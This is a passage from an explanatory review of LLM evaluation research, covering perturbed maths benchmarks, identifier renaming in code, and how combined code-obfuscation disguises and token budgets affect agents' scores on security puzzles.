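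They confirmed that the numbers in the new versions tend to be larger. They then gave every question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in it. A question containing 20 and 50 has a load of 3, and one containing 200 and 500 has a load of 5. Once the mixed model took this load into account, the fall was no longer significant for four of the eight models, but larger numbers don't necessarily explain the whole fall in all four. Most of the effect remained for gemma-2b, whose estimated odds of answering a new version correctly were 0.42 times those on the original without this adjustment and 0.49 times with it.

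Długosz and colleagues then rewrote the worked examples that precede each question in four other styles. Two styles asked the model for a short Python program, so that Python did the arithmetic. Five of the eight models showed no significant fall in any of the four styles. With the simpler program style, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions, so its trouble seems to have been with arithmetic. For two others, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no better explanation than learned patterns, but they add that these models may simply be very sensitive to prompt format.

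All that remains of the original claim is that small models from 2023 and 2024 tended to do somewhat worse when the numbers changed. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse, but they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to contain easy numbers, every model would do worse on the new versions. The lack of statistical significance doesn't show that there was no drop either. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points and the drop still wasn't significant, because 100 templates are too few to detect a drop of that size reliably. The strongest models had little drop to explain, as GPT-4o had lost only 0.1 points in 2024.

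### How selecting solved tasks creates a drop

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, a solver that truly understood a question would solve every renamed version of it. They therefore take the questions a model has already answered correctly and ask how many renamed versions of them it also solves, and they show that Gemma2-9b does not solve them all.

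Selecting tasks in this way produces a drop even if the model has memorised nothing. Imagine a model that solves any question with a probability of 80%, whatever the names in it:

| | Originals solved | Renamed versions solved |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 questions it solved at first | 80 of 80 | about 64 of 80 |
| The 20 questions it failed at first | 0 of 20 | about 16 of 20 |
| All 100 questions | 80 of 100 | about 80 of 100 |

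An evaluator who looked only at the first row would report a drop of 20 points, although the renaming had no effect. The improvement in the second row is equally meaningless. Both changes are examples of regression to the mean. A set of problems chosen because the model solved them includes some it solved by luck, and it may fail those on the next test. The memorisation score that Xie and colleagues used for knights-and-knaves puzzles also starts from puzzles the model has solved, so the same effect can inflate it.

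One remedy is to choose the tasks with one run and score the originals in a second. The imaginary model would then solve about 64 of its 80 chosen originals, the same as for the renamed versions. A second run doesn't help if the model always gives the same answer to the same text, because a lucky match between model and wording will repeat. In that case the evaluator should keep all the tasks, including the ones the model failed.

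Mirzadeh and colleagues still have a point about reliability, since 80% accuracy would be too low for a calculator. But a model can be unreliable without having memorised the answers.

### Clauses that do not matter

The irrelevant clauses caused much larger falls, which ICLR Blogposts found to be statistically significant for all 25 models. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

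This may not be a failure of reasoning. People seldom mention a detail in a question for no reason, and a pupil might also suspect that the small fruit were not supposed to count. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. One question asked what Liam should pay now for some school supplies. It gave the current prices and added that prices had been 10% lower last year, and the model o1-preview took 10% off.

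A rerun in March 2026 suggests that ambiguous clauses caused much of the drop. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, which produced a drop of about the original size. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 added clauses to be truly irrelevant. With those clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most about 2 points, which could be chance. The filter may have favoured clauses that were easy to ignore, so the result doesn't prove that the models can no longer be distracted. Even so, a model that subtracts the five kiwis is treating an irrelevant detail as relevant, which is a different fault from reciting a stored answer.

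### Keeping the method or breaking it

Changing the numbers in a problem can expose a memorised answer but not a memorised method, which still works on the new numbers. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to detect both. They started with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American school competitions, and had 12 doctoral students write two new versions of each, both with new answers. The "simple" version can be solved in the same way as the original, while the "hard" version looks almost the same but can't be solved by the original method.

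In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The solver has to find the probability that the three sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a fixed order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must therefore sit together with the second speaker in the middle. When three people sit together, the second speaker is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. It solved the hard version in half of 20 attempts.

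The researchers tested 18 models. Five of them give an idea of the results (percentages correct):

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The simple versions provide some of the best evidence of memorisation in this line of work because Huang and colleagues took problems from both the training and test parts of MATH. MetaMath-13B's score on the training part fell from 32.3% on the original problems to 7.3% on the simple versions, while its score on the test part rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. If the new numbers had simply made the problems harder, the model should have done worse on both parts. Llama-3.1-8B showed a milder version of this pattern, falling about 10 points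 on the training part and rising slightly on the test part. The results for stronger models were mixed. GPT-4o lost 7.9 points on the training part and only 0.9 on the test part, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost slightly more on the test part, and o1-mini's score barely changed on the training part.

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions, but those versions are harder by design. Some need a general formula where the original could be solved by trying every case. A student who had never seen the originals would presumably also do worse on the hard versions, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of memorisation.

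The wrong answers are more informative. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, mostly because the model had applied the original problem's method or assumed its conditions. These percentages rest on few cases and on the researchers' own judgement. One original problem asks for all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation, while its hard version changes the equation and asks only for the smallest solution. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini still listed several solutions, as if answering the original question. The clearest sign of recall would have been giving the exact answer to the original problem, but for 15 of the 18 models this happened in fewer than 10% of the errors on hard versions.

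In another experiment, the researchers put the original problem and its solution into the prompt, which gave the model something close to a perfect memory of it. This helped nearly all the models on the simple versions. On the hard versions it corrected some answers but made others wrong, and for most models the net gain was below 5 points. So a familiar solution can mislead a model as well as help it, and a test that changes only the numbers would not show this.

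### New words with the same numbers

The cleanest way to test the effect of wording is to keep the numbers the same. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) uses 130 competition problems, half from MATH and half from other past contests. Two language models wrote four variants of each, with a new story, new phrasing and a new letter for the unknown, and the researchers checked the results by hand. A problem about two dog walkers with 16 and 12 dogs became one about two collectors with 16 and 12 rare books, with the same equation and solution.

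Of the 34 models tested, 28 scored lower on the variants. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a very small model, fell the most, from 75.4% to 63.8%. Among larger open models, Qwen3-32B fell from 89.2% to 84.8%. GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, a difference equivalent to one problem in 130, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2 points. Changing the story barely affected the scores of these two leading models of 2025, which newer systems have since overtaken. Golsefid's results are similar, as rewording didn't make scores collapse for any of those four models.

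Kirtane and colleagues take the falls as a sign that many models rely on surface features. The evidence for any single model is thin. For a model that solves about 85% of the problems, chance alone shifts the score on 130 originals by about 3 points either way, and most of the reported falls were smaller than 6 points. The researchers also chose this type of rewrite after trying four types on a single problem, partly because strong models did worst on it. That choice makes a fall somewhat more likely.

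The results also don't look much like memorisation of a famous benchmark. MATH is one of the most widely used collections of maths problems, so if models had memorised answers, their scores should fall more on variants of MATH problems than on variants of the other contest problems. But 19 of the 34 models did relatively worse on the variants of the other problems, and only 15 did relatively worse on those from MATH. The two Claude models lost about 6 points on the other problems and less than half a point on MATH. However, the other problems also come from public contests, so models may have seen them too. They were also harder for almost every model, and a model that only just solves a problem is more likely to fail when anything about it changes.

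## How much do models depend on the names in code?

Changing only the names in a school maths problem had little effect in GSM-Symbolic, which is unsurprising because a sum about toys is the same whoever owns them. Names in code carry far more information. They don't affect what the program does, but a reader can tell from a name such as `count_vowels` what a function is for.

A model may do worse after renaming because the old names helped it recall a known program. But names are also legitimate evidence of what code does, and people use them too. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which descriptive names helped programmers find faults faster and misleading cues gave them a false first impression.

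### Summaries and predictions without the names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, renamed Python programs in four ways:

- **Placeholders** show only what kind of thing a name refers to, such as `class1`, `method1` or `var1`.
- **Look-alike strings** are long runs of nearly identical characters.
- **Terms from another field** are real words in the wrong place, such as `glucagon_d6` in a program that has nothing to do with medicine.
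- **Misleading names** suggest the wrong behaviour. For example, a function that adds numbers up becomes `compute_max`.

The programs came from two collections. ClassEval contains classes (bundles of related functions) that resemble everyday software and use descriptive names about eight characters long. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contests, where names are typically two characters long.

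In the first task, models summarised what each program was for, and GPT-4o marked the summaries out of 100:

| Model | ClassEval, original | ClassEval, renamed | LiveCodeBench, original | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

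The scores for ClassEval fell by 11 to 29 points. GPT-4o recognised one of its classes as the game Minesweeper from the original code, but after the renaming it described, line by line, how the program updates a grid. That description may be accurate, but it leaves out the program's purpose. A programmer who had never seen the original might miss it too, so the drop shows that names help convey purpose, not that the model had memorised the class. Scores for the contest programs fell much less because their original names revealed little.

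The second task should not depend on names at all. The model received a program and an input and had to predict the output without running the code. Le and colleagues kept only the more complicated programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each five times. The drops below, in percentage points, are averages over the same four models:

| New names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
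|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Look-alike strings | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Terms from another field | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Misleading names | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Each ClassEval program counts for 2.7 points, so several of these average falls amount to one or two programs. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest single fall, from 80.2% to 56.4% on LiveCodeBench with look-alike strings.

Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names helped the models recall memorised outputs. To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs that changed the correct output of each program, and left out programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false. They then counted how often a model gave the old output, which was now wrong. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 with look-alike strings and 2 with misleading names. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3, and DeepSeek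 V3 never gave an old output. On ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 gave the old output twice and GPT-4o once, and renaming removed all three cases.

This is good evidence that names can trigger recall. A model might also produce an old output through an ordinary mistake if the new input resembles the old one, but renaming should not make such mistakes less common.

Recall doesn't explain most of the drop in accuracy, though. Misleading names reduced the number of old outputs the most, yet they lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench the least. DeepSeek V3 lost 7.5 points there with look-alike strings, although it showed no sign of recalling outputs. And in three of the four schemes, accuracy fell more on the contest programs than on the ClassEval programs, even though the contest programs' original names contained less information. A simpler explanation is that the new names were hard to work with. A model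 that traces a program step by step has to keep several nearly identical strings apart, and odd strings break into more tokens, as they did in the renamed TLA+ specifications.

Le and colleagues released the renamed classes as a benchmark called ClassEval-Obf, which saves other evaluators the work of renaming. But the benchmark is public and doesn't change. Chen and colleagues warn that fixed variants of this kind can end up in training data, so they generate new names for each evaluation.

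### Wrong names and missing names

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of removing useful names separately from the effect of adding misleading ones. They showed models a function with two descriptions, one correct and one of an unrelated function, and asked which was correct. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99.0% of the time with the original names and did equally well with placeholders, but its accuracy fell to 76.1% with names borrowed from the unrelated function. Two other models showed almost the same pattern. The weakest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, fell from 92.8% to 81.4% with placeholders and to 52.4% with borrowed names, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

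So most of these models could manage without informative names, but often relied on false names even when the code contradicted them. This is a weakness in reading code and has little to do with memorised answers. The models are old, but the problem has not disappeared. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that wrong but plausible names survived in the code the model reconstructed.

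The effect almost vanished when the answer was obvious from context. Shen and colleagues picked 317 variables whose type (number, text, list and so on) was clear from the surrounding code, and asked three models to name the type. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

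### Consistent renaming and scrambling

All the renaming so far was consistent, with one new name per variable, because otherwise the program would not keep its meaning:

```python
# Original
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price

# Consistent renaming
prices = 0
for total in price:
    prices = prices + total

# Scrambling
price = 0
for total in prices:
    prices = total + total
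```

If the list contains 3 and 5, the original ends with 8 in `total`. The second version swaps the three names, which makes it confusing to read, but it still adds up the list and ends with 8 in `prices`. The third version picks one of the same three names at random for each mention. The starting value of 0 is now never used, each step overwrites the result of the last, and no variable ends up holding 8. Scrambling has broken the flow of data, which is the set of links between where a program stores a value and where it uses it.

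Scrambled code can still serve as a control, even though it is not a variant of the original. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) used it to find out how models choose names. Variable names are usually lost when developers turn source code into a finished program. A decompiler reconstructs readable code from the program but has to invent names such as `param_1` and `iVar1`. A language model can then suggest better ones. If it suggests `count`, it may have traced the data and worked out that the variable counts something, or it may have recognised a textbook function.

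Asjad gave Claude Sonnet 5 each function in three forms: as the decompiler produced it, consistently renamed, and scrambled. He used 25 textbook functions and 20 new ones, which he wrote after settling his analysis plan and kept unpublished. He measured how similar the model's names were in meaning to the programmer's original names. He calls the score that remains on scrambled code the memorization floor. The model can't have earned that part of its score by following the data, because scrambling left no coherent data flow to follow.

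On the new functions, the model's names scored 0.309, compared with 0.237 for chance and 0.435 for acceptable synonyms written by hand. Scrambling the code made practically no difference. The score on intact code minus the score on scrambled code was −0.001, with a 95% range from −0.034 to 0.030. A second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, also showed no detectable difference.

"Memorization" is a misleading label for this result, since neither model could have memorised unpublished functions. The models may have relied on general habits, such as calling a loop counter `i`. They may also have used the arithmetic, comparisons, constants and loop shapes that scrambling leaves in place. One of the textbook functions counts vowels, and Claude Sonnet 5 named a variable `vowel_count` or `vowelCount` in all three conditions. Any comparisons with the letters a, e, i, o and u would have survived the scrambling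 and revealed the function's purpose. Asjad acknowledges this alternative explanation and says ruling it out would take a further test that changes the operations but keeps the names.

The measurement is also imprecise. The model beat chance by only 0.072, and given the range, up to 0.030 of that could have come from the information that scrambling destroyed.

The two kinds of renaming are easy to confuse. In his first attempt, Asjad meant to destroy the flow of data, but his program renamed consistently, and a full draft of the paper included conclusions about data flow based on it. He found the mistake by counting how many pairs of mentions of the same value still shared a name. All of them did after consistent renaming, compared with about 19%, which is close to chance, after proper scrambling of most of the functions.

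### Proofs with meaningless names

Models can also rely on names in formal mathematics. In the proof language Lean, the theorem `add_comm` states that a + b = b + a. A model that has seen many Lean proofs can use the theorem without reading what it states. If the name is a random string, the model has to work out from the statement where the theorem applies.

Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested this with the Natural Number Game, a set of exercises that builds up arithmetic from a few basic rules. Each of the 68 problems came with all the definitions and earlier theorems that the model was allowed to use, so it had no need to remember a library. Li garbled the names of definitions, operators, rules and theorems at five levels of severity. The probability of replacing each character was

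P = λ^2.5,

where λ is the noise level. At λ = 0.4 about one character in ten changes, and at λ = 1 they all do. Random insertions and deletions altered the names further. Five models attempted every problem five times at each level, including the original, and Lean checked the proofs.

Accuracy varied significantly with the noise level for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both did worse on the garbled versions. Accuracy did not change significantly for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which work through a problem at length before answering. Li concludes that these reasoning models can manage without meaningful names. That is plausible, but the test could have missed a small drop, and GPT-5's result was fairly close to significance (p = 0.086).

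All five models took longer on the garbled problems. Li attributes this to extra reasoning, though writing out awkward names also takes time. Partly garbled names sometimes did more harm than fully random ones, perhaps because the remaining fragments misled the models. The models also had to submit each proof without seeing error messages from Lean, so a single miscopied name could make a proof fail even if the idea behind it was correct.

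### Why the results on renaming seem to conflict

For agents that could run code, the effect of renaming differed greatly between two studies. It barely mattered on the short security puzzles used by Honarvar and colleagues, but in large repositories it hurt performance more than any other single change Chen and colleagues tried.

| Task | Could the model run the code? | Did it have to find the relevant code? | Effect of renaming |
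|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output (Le and colleagues) | No | No | Average drops of 2 to 14 points |
| Short security puzzles (Honarvar and colleagues) | Yes | Rarely | From 98.0% to 97.3% solved |
| Repairing bugs in large repositories (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Drops of 6.0 to 7.4 points |

Being able to run the code may explain the difference between the first two rows. An agent that can run a short program doesn't need to work out its output by reading it, and agents used Python more than any other command on the security puzzles. Three of the 16 puzzles required little more than running the supplied script. But this can't explain the third row, because the agents in the repositories could run code too. With all the disguises in place, small trial runs made up 31% of DeepSeek-v4-Flash's additional actions and only 4% of GPT-5.4-mini's. Yet renaming alone lowered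 their scores by almost the same amount, 6.0 and 6.4 points.

Agents read very little of a large repository, so the size of the program is not a sufficient explanation either. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *RepoMirage* that GPT-5 opened only one file in 54% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, and no more than three in 88%. An agent can only work like this if it has some way to choose which files to open, and names are the obvious guide.

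The evidence is strongest for the need to search. When Chen and colleagues applied all their disguises at once, more than 80% of the additional actions in the two models they analysed went on exploring the repository rather than editing or testing. One bug in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, involved the method `get_FOO_display()`. In the original repository, the agent searched for that pattern in the folder where Django keeps such code and found the fault almost immediately. In the disguised repository, it had to list folders, search source and test files, and read the surrounding code before it was sure. It submitted the same repair, but after 217 actions instead of 37. The limit was 250, so it would have failed if the search had taken slightly longer.

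The security puzzles suggest the same conclusion, though the evidence is only suggestive because the uncertainty ranges for the scores touch or overlap. Renaming lowered scores by less than one point on the clean programs, but by about 7 points on programs padded with useless loops and 8 on those padded with several kinds of useless code. Agents hardly used the text-search command `grep` on the original puzzles, but it became their second most common command on the most heavily padded ones. Padding makes a program both longer and harder to search, so these results don't fully separate the two effects. Another difference is that Honarvar and colleagues had chosen puzzles that strong models solved reliably, and an agent that solves a puzzle easily can handle some extra difficulty.

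Memory may still explain part of the conflict, even if search explains most of it. Chen and colleagues disguised the names in both the bug report and the code, so the agent could still search for any name it had been given. But it lost the ordinary meaning of those names and any knowledge it had of how Django arranges its files. Meaningful names would help with any well-written project, while knowledge of Django's file layout comes from having seen Django before.

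A direct test would be to tell the agent which lines contain the bug, in both the original and the renamed repository. If the names mainly help the agent find the bug, most of the drop in performance caused by renaming should disappear.

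## What happens when several changes are combined?

Composition means applying several transformations to the same task, one after another. Companies that protect their software and criminals who hide malware usually combine techniques in this way. On the short security puzzles, renaming barely hurt the models' performance until the programs also contained useless code. Testing each transformation separately would have missed this effect.

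In *Evaluation of Large Language Models on Code Obfuscation (Student Abstract)*, Swindle, McNealy and colleagues (2024) asked models to detect disguised code and work out what it did. The hardest cases to detect combined several simple transformations, and models answered only 20–40% of these correctly. A low score on a combination doesn't by itself show that the changes made each other harder to handle. An evaluator also needs the score for each change alone.

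### How to tell whether damage compounds

The simplest expectation is that drops add up. If one change costs 5 points and another costs 10, the two together should cost 15. The interaction is the departure from this expectation:

interaction = joint drop − sum of the single drops.

Suppose the drops from each change alone add up to 15 points. If the joint drop is 25 points, the interaction is +10, and the combined changes do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. If the joint drop is 12 points, the interaction is −3, and their effects partly overlap.

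The effects of two changes can also multiply. Suppose a model solves every original task, and each change independently causes failure in a fifth of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Either change alone lowers the success rate to 80%, and both together lower it to 80% of 80%, or 64%. The joint drop is 36 points, while the single drops sum to 40. So two independent changes produce a slightly negative interaction, here −4 points, even though neither makes the other easier.

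### Sixteen puzzles in 24 versions

Honarvar and colleagues designed their families of security puzzles to measure such effects. In one puzzle, a program encrypts a message by keeping the first letter the same, moving the second letter one place along the alphabet, the third letter two places, and so on, so that FLAG becomes FMCJ. The agent receives the program and the encrypted message and has to recover the original message.

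The researchers began with 38 puzzles that could be solved in Python, drawn from two public collections, Cybench and InterCode. Strong models of the time reliably solved 21 of them within 200,000 tokens and almost never solved the others. The researchers kept only those 21, because making a puzzle harder would teach them nothing if models already failed it, then removed five of them whose files or reference solutions caused problems. Of the remaining 16, three require the agent to decrypt something and three require little more than running a script. The other ten require it to inspect or alter the supplied program, for instance by deleting a line that makes it stop early.

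They used seven transformations:

| Label | What it does |
|---|---|
| R | Renames all variables, functions and classes |
| T1 | Inserts nested loops that never run |
| T2 | Inserts conditions that never hold, or wraps existing code in error handling |
| T3 | Inserts unused functions |
| T4 | Inserts comments, some plausible and some nonsense in several languages |
| T5 | Applies T1 to T4 in turn, each in a limited amount |
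| O | Runs PyObfuscator, which encrypts text strings and compresses the program |

Each version of a puzzle uses one of T1 to T5 or none of them, which gives six options. Renaming may come before this step and the obfuscator after it, so each puzzle has 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions. These form a tree in which each version has one more step than its parent, so comparing the two shows what the last step adds to the earlier disguises. For example, T5 lowers the solve rate by 34.0 points on a program with its original names, and by 41.6 points on a renamed one.

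The study tested nine models, all released in 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Four of them were also run with a higher reasoning setting, making 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times, for 16 × 24 × 13 × 5 = 24,960 runs, or 1,040 for each of the 24 kinds of version.

### Mild changes with a large joint effect

Without the obfuscator, no single change lowered the solve rate by as much as 10 points:

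| Changes | Solved (%) | 90% range | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 96.7–99.3 | – |
| Renaming | 97.3 | 95.8–98.9 | 0.7 |
| Comments | 97.0 | 95.1–98.9 | 1.0 |
| Conditions | 95.1 | 93.0–97.2 | 2.9 |
| Functions | 94.3 | 91.9–96.8 | 3.7 |
| Loops | 88.5 | 85.4–91.5 | 9.5 |
| All four insertions | 64.0 | 58.9–69.2 | 34.0 |
| Renaming and all four insertions | 55.7 | 50.3–61.1 | 42.3 |
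| Obfuscator | 28.4 | 22.8–33.9 | 69.6 |

The four insertions lowered the solve rate by 9.5, 2.9, 3.7 and 1.0 points when applied separately, a total of 17.1 points. Together they lowered it by 34.0 points, so the interaction is +16.9 points. If each insertion had independently caused its own share of attempts to fail, agents would still have solved about 82% of the combined versions, but they solved 64%.

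The interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. If the errors in the six solve rates were independent, the reported ranges would put the interaction between about 9 and 25 points. This is only a rough guide, because every rate is based on the same 16 puzzles, and a different set of puzzles might give different results.

The comparison probably understates the effect. T5 limited the amount of each kind of insertion, which kept the program about as long as if it had received only one kind. The combined version therefore contained less of each kind than the versions that tested them separately. If each kind appeared at a quarter of its usual amount and caused a quarter of its usual drop, the expected total drop would be about 4 points instead of 17.

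Since length was roughly constant, the mixture itself seems to have caused much of the drop in performance. Later insertions can land inside earlier ones, so an unused function may sit inside a loop that never runs. And an agent that has learned to skip one kind of useless code still has to recognise the others. Honarvar and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

Renaming became more harmful in the same way. Its interaction was +6.6 points with loops, +4.2 with functions and +3.4 with conditions, but only +0.2 with comments. Python ignores comments, so an agent can safely ignore them too. Swindle and colleagues found in 2024 that misleading documentation fooled models, but misleading comments hardly affected the models of late 2025.

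### From extra work to failed puzzles

With the combined insertions, the agents used nearly twice as many commands over all runs, up from 4,440 on the original puzzles to 8,776 on T5. Renaming alone raised the total only to 4,535. Much of the increase came from searching. Agents used `sed`, which can print chosen lines of a file, 124 times on the originals and 943 times on T5. In one successful run on a renamed and cluttered encryption puzzle, DeepSeek V3.2 searched for standard functions that convert between numbers and text, then printed the ten or so lines around a match. The search worked because the disguise renames only what the program defines, not Python's own functions.

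Of all the failures in the experiment, 97.9% happened because the agent ran out of tokens. Another 1.1% followed three wrong answers, and 1% came from a limit of 50 messages on the InterCode puzzles. Most failures occurred on versions that had gone through the obfuscator, but the token limit also caused most of the failures on the two readable versions with all four insertions. The solve rates imply about 10,900 failures in total, of which roughly 230 had another cause. The agent failed about 835 times on those two versions, so even if all 230 occurred there, the token limit would still account for nearly three quarters of the failures on them.

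A fixed budget can make damage compound even when the extra work merely adds up. Imagine a puzzle that takes 60,000 tokens in its original form, and four changes that each add 40,000:

| Changes applied | Tokens needed | Result with a limit of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | Solved |
| Any one | 100,000 | Solved |
| Any two | 140,000 | Solved |
| Any three | 180,000 | Solved |
| All four | 220,000 | Failed |

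Each change appears harmless when tested alone, because the agent has tokens to spare. With all four combined, the agent runs out of tokens and is certain to fail a task it was certain to complete before, even though the fourth change adds no more work than the first.

The published counts of tool calls fit this account. Averaged over the 13 configurations, agents made 4.5 calls per run on the originals. Loops added 2.2 calls, functions 1.1, conditions 0.9 and comments 0.3, for a total of about 4.5, and combining all four changes added 4.8. The extra calls were therefore close to additive, while the drop in solve rate was twice the sum of the separate drops. The agreement is only approximate, since a tool call can use few tokens or many, and a run that exhausts its budget stops before the agent has finished its work.

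Higher reasoning settings did not consistently improve results. Honarvar and colleagues scored each configuration by how often it would beat another, randomly chosen configuration on a random version of a puzzle, counting a tie as half a win. A higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5.1's score from 46.4% to 52.4%, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60.4% to 56.1%, and changed the scores of Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Max by about a point or less. Longer reasoning might help an agent plan its search, but it also uses tokens, which were already the main constraint.

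### Why other changes seem harmless after the obfuscator

The four insertions lowered the solve rate by 34.0 points on readable code. On code that then went through the obfuscator, they lowered it by only 3.7 points, from 28.4% to 24.7%. This smaller drop does not necessarily mean that clutter stops mattering once the program is compressed.

The drops from the single changes sum to 103.6 points, but the combined drop can't be that large because the score starts at 98.0%. Three puzzles also limit how far the score can fall, because the agent only has to run a script to solve them. An obfuscated program still does the same thing when it runs, so agents solved these puzzles almost every time without reading the code. Solving them every time would give 18.75 points, or 3/16 of the maximum score, so no disguise that preserves the program's behaviour could push the average much below that.

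Subtracting those 18.75 points and dividing by 13/16 gives the solve rate on the other puzzles:

| Version | All 16 puzzles (%) | The 13 others (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Four insertions | 64.0 | 55.7 |
| Obfuscator | 28.4 | 11.9 |
| Loops, then obfuscator | 24.6 | 7.2 |
| Conditions, then obfuscator | 22.9 | 5.1 |
| Four insertions, then obfuscator | 24.7 | 7.3 |

On these 13 puzzles, the four insertions eliminated 43% of the successes on readable code and 38% of those on obfuscated code, where there were few successes to begin with. These similar proportions are close to what we would expect if the effects multiply. It makes sense that clutter would still matter, since an agent that undoes the compression still has to read the code it recovers.

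The match may be partly luck. With the obfuscator applied, adding only loops or only conditions did as much harm as all four insertions together, which multiplying the effects would not predict. The ranges for all 12 obfuscated versions also overlap. Still, some direct evidence suggests that the extra layers matter. Agents occasionally solved one of the InterCode puzzles when the obfuscator was the only disguise, but never when another transformation had been applied first.

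The original puzzles have the opposite problem, because agents scored 98.0% on them. They failed too rarely for the score to reflect how much effort a puzzle took, so a change could use up most of their spare tokens without affecting it. To see how changes interact, an evaluator needs tasks that the model solves some of the time under each disguise, and should report separately on tasks that it always or never solves.

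### What a larger budget might change

Honarvar and colleagues accept that some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more tokens, but argue that the disguised tasks would still take more effort. It is uncertain how many would have succeeded, because an agent that reaches the token limit may be close to the answer or making no progress.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the best reason to expect a larger token budget to make a difference. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested agents on 71 security puzzles with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, 250 times the budget in the study of disguised puzzles. Larger budgets raised scores substantially, and newer models generally made better use of them. But these puzzles were not disguised, and the agents could keep submitting answers and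 learn whether each was right, so the results don't show how much a larger budget would reduce the drop in scores caused by a disguise.

Results from Cybench support the same conclusion. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) capped each run of DeepSeek v4 Flash at $2.10, and the model solved 86.4% of the challenges. With a cap of $0.80, it would have solved 76.1%.

Extra tokens helped much less in other tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated smaller token budgets by counting only the successful runs that would have finished within each limit. Success rates rose much more slowly after about 150,000 tokens, and a budget of 5 million offered almost no additional benefit. The value of extra tokens evidently depends on the model and the task.

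The most informative result would be a plot of solve rates on originals and variants at every budget. If the curves met at a high budget, the disguise would only be making the tasks take more work. If a gap remained however large the budget, the disguise would be stopping the agent from solving some tasks that it could solve in their original form.

Such a test should use current models, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the disguised puzzles on them. This gap matters because models have improved quickly. When Honarvar and colleagues chose their puzzles, the models they tried could reliably solve only 2 of the 18 Python puzzles in Cybench within the token limit. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of all 39 Cybench challenges in tests by Kassianik and colleagues, though under a different budget. A rerun could start from much harder puzzles, where the effect of a disguise would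 be less likely to be missed.

Refusals would make the results harder to interpret. In the same tests, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench runs and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, and each refusal counted as a failure. A disguised program may look more like malware than the original. If a model refused the variants more often for that reason, its lower score would look like a drop in skill.

### Six layers of disguise on compiled programs

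Damage that grows and then levels off can also come from how researchers score the answers. *BinDeObfBench*, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), applies up to six techniques to C and C++ programs. The techniques include flattening the order of execution, adding false branches and replacing simple arithmetic with convoluted formulas. There are 63 possible combinations, ranging from one technique at a time at level 1 to all six at level 6. The researchers compile each program, run the result through a decompiler, and ask a model to remove the disguise.

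They can't run the restored code, so they measure how closely it resembles the undisguised version. One score counts matching short sequences of tokens. A second, meant to capture meaning, is

0.55 × similarity judged by a small language model + 0.45 × overlap in features such as inputs and function calls.

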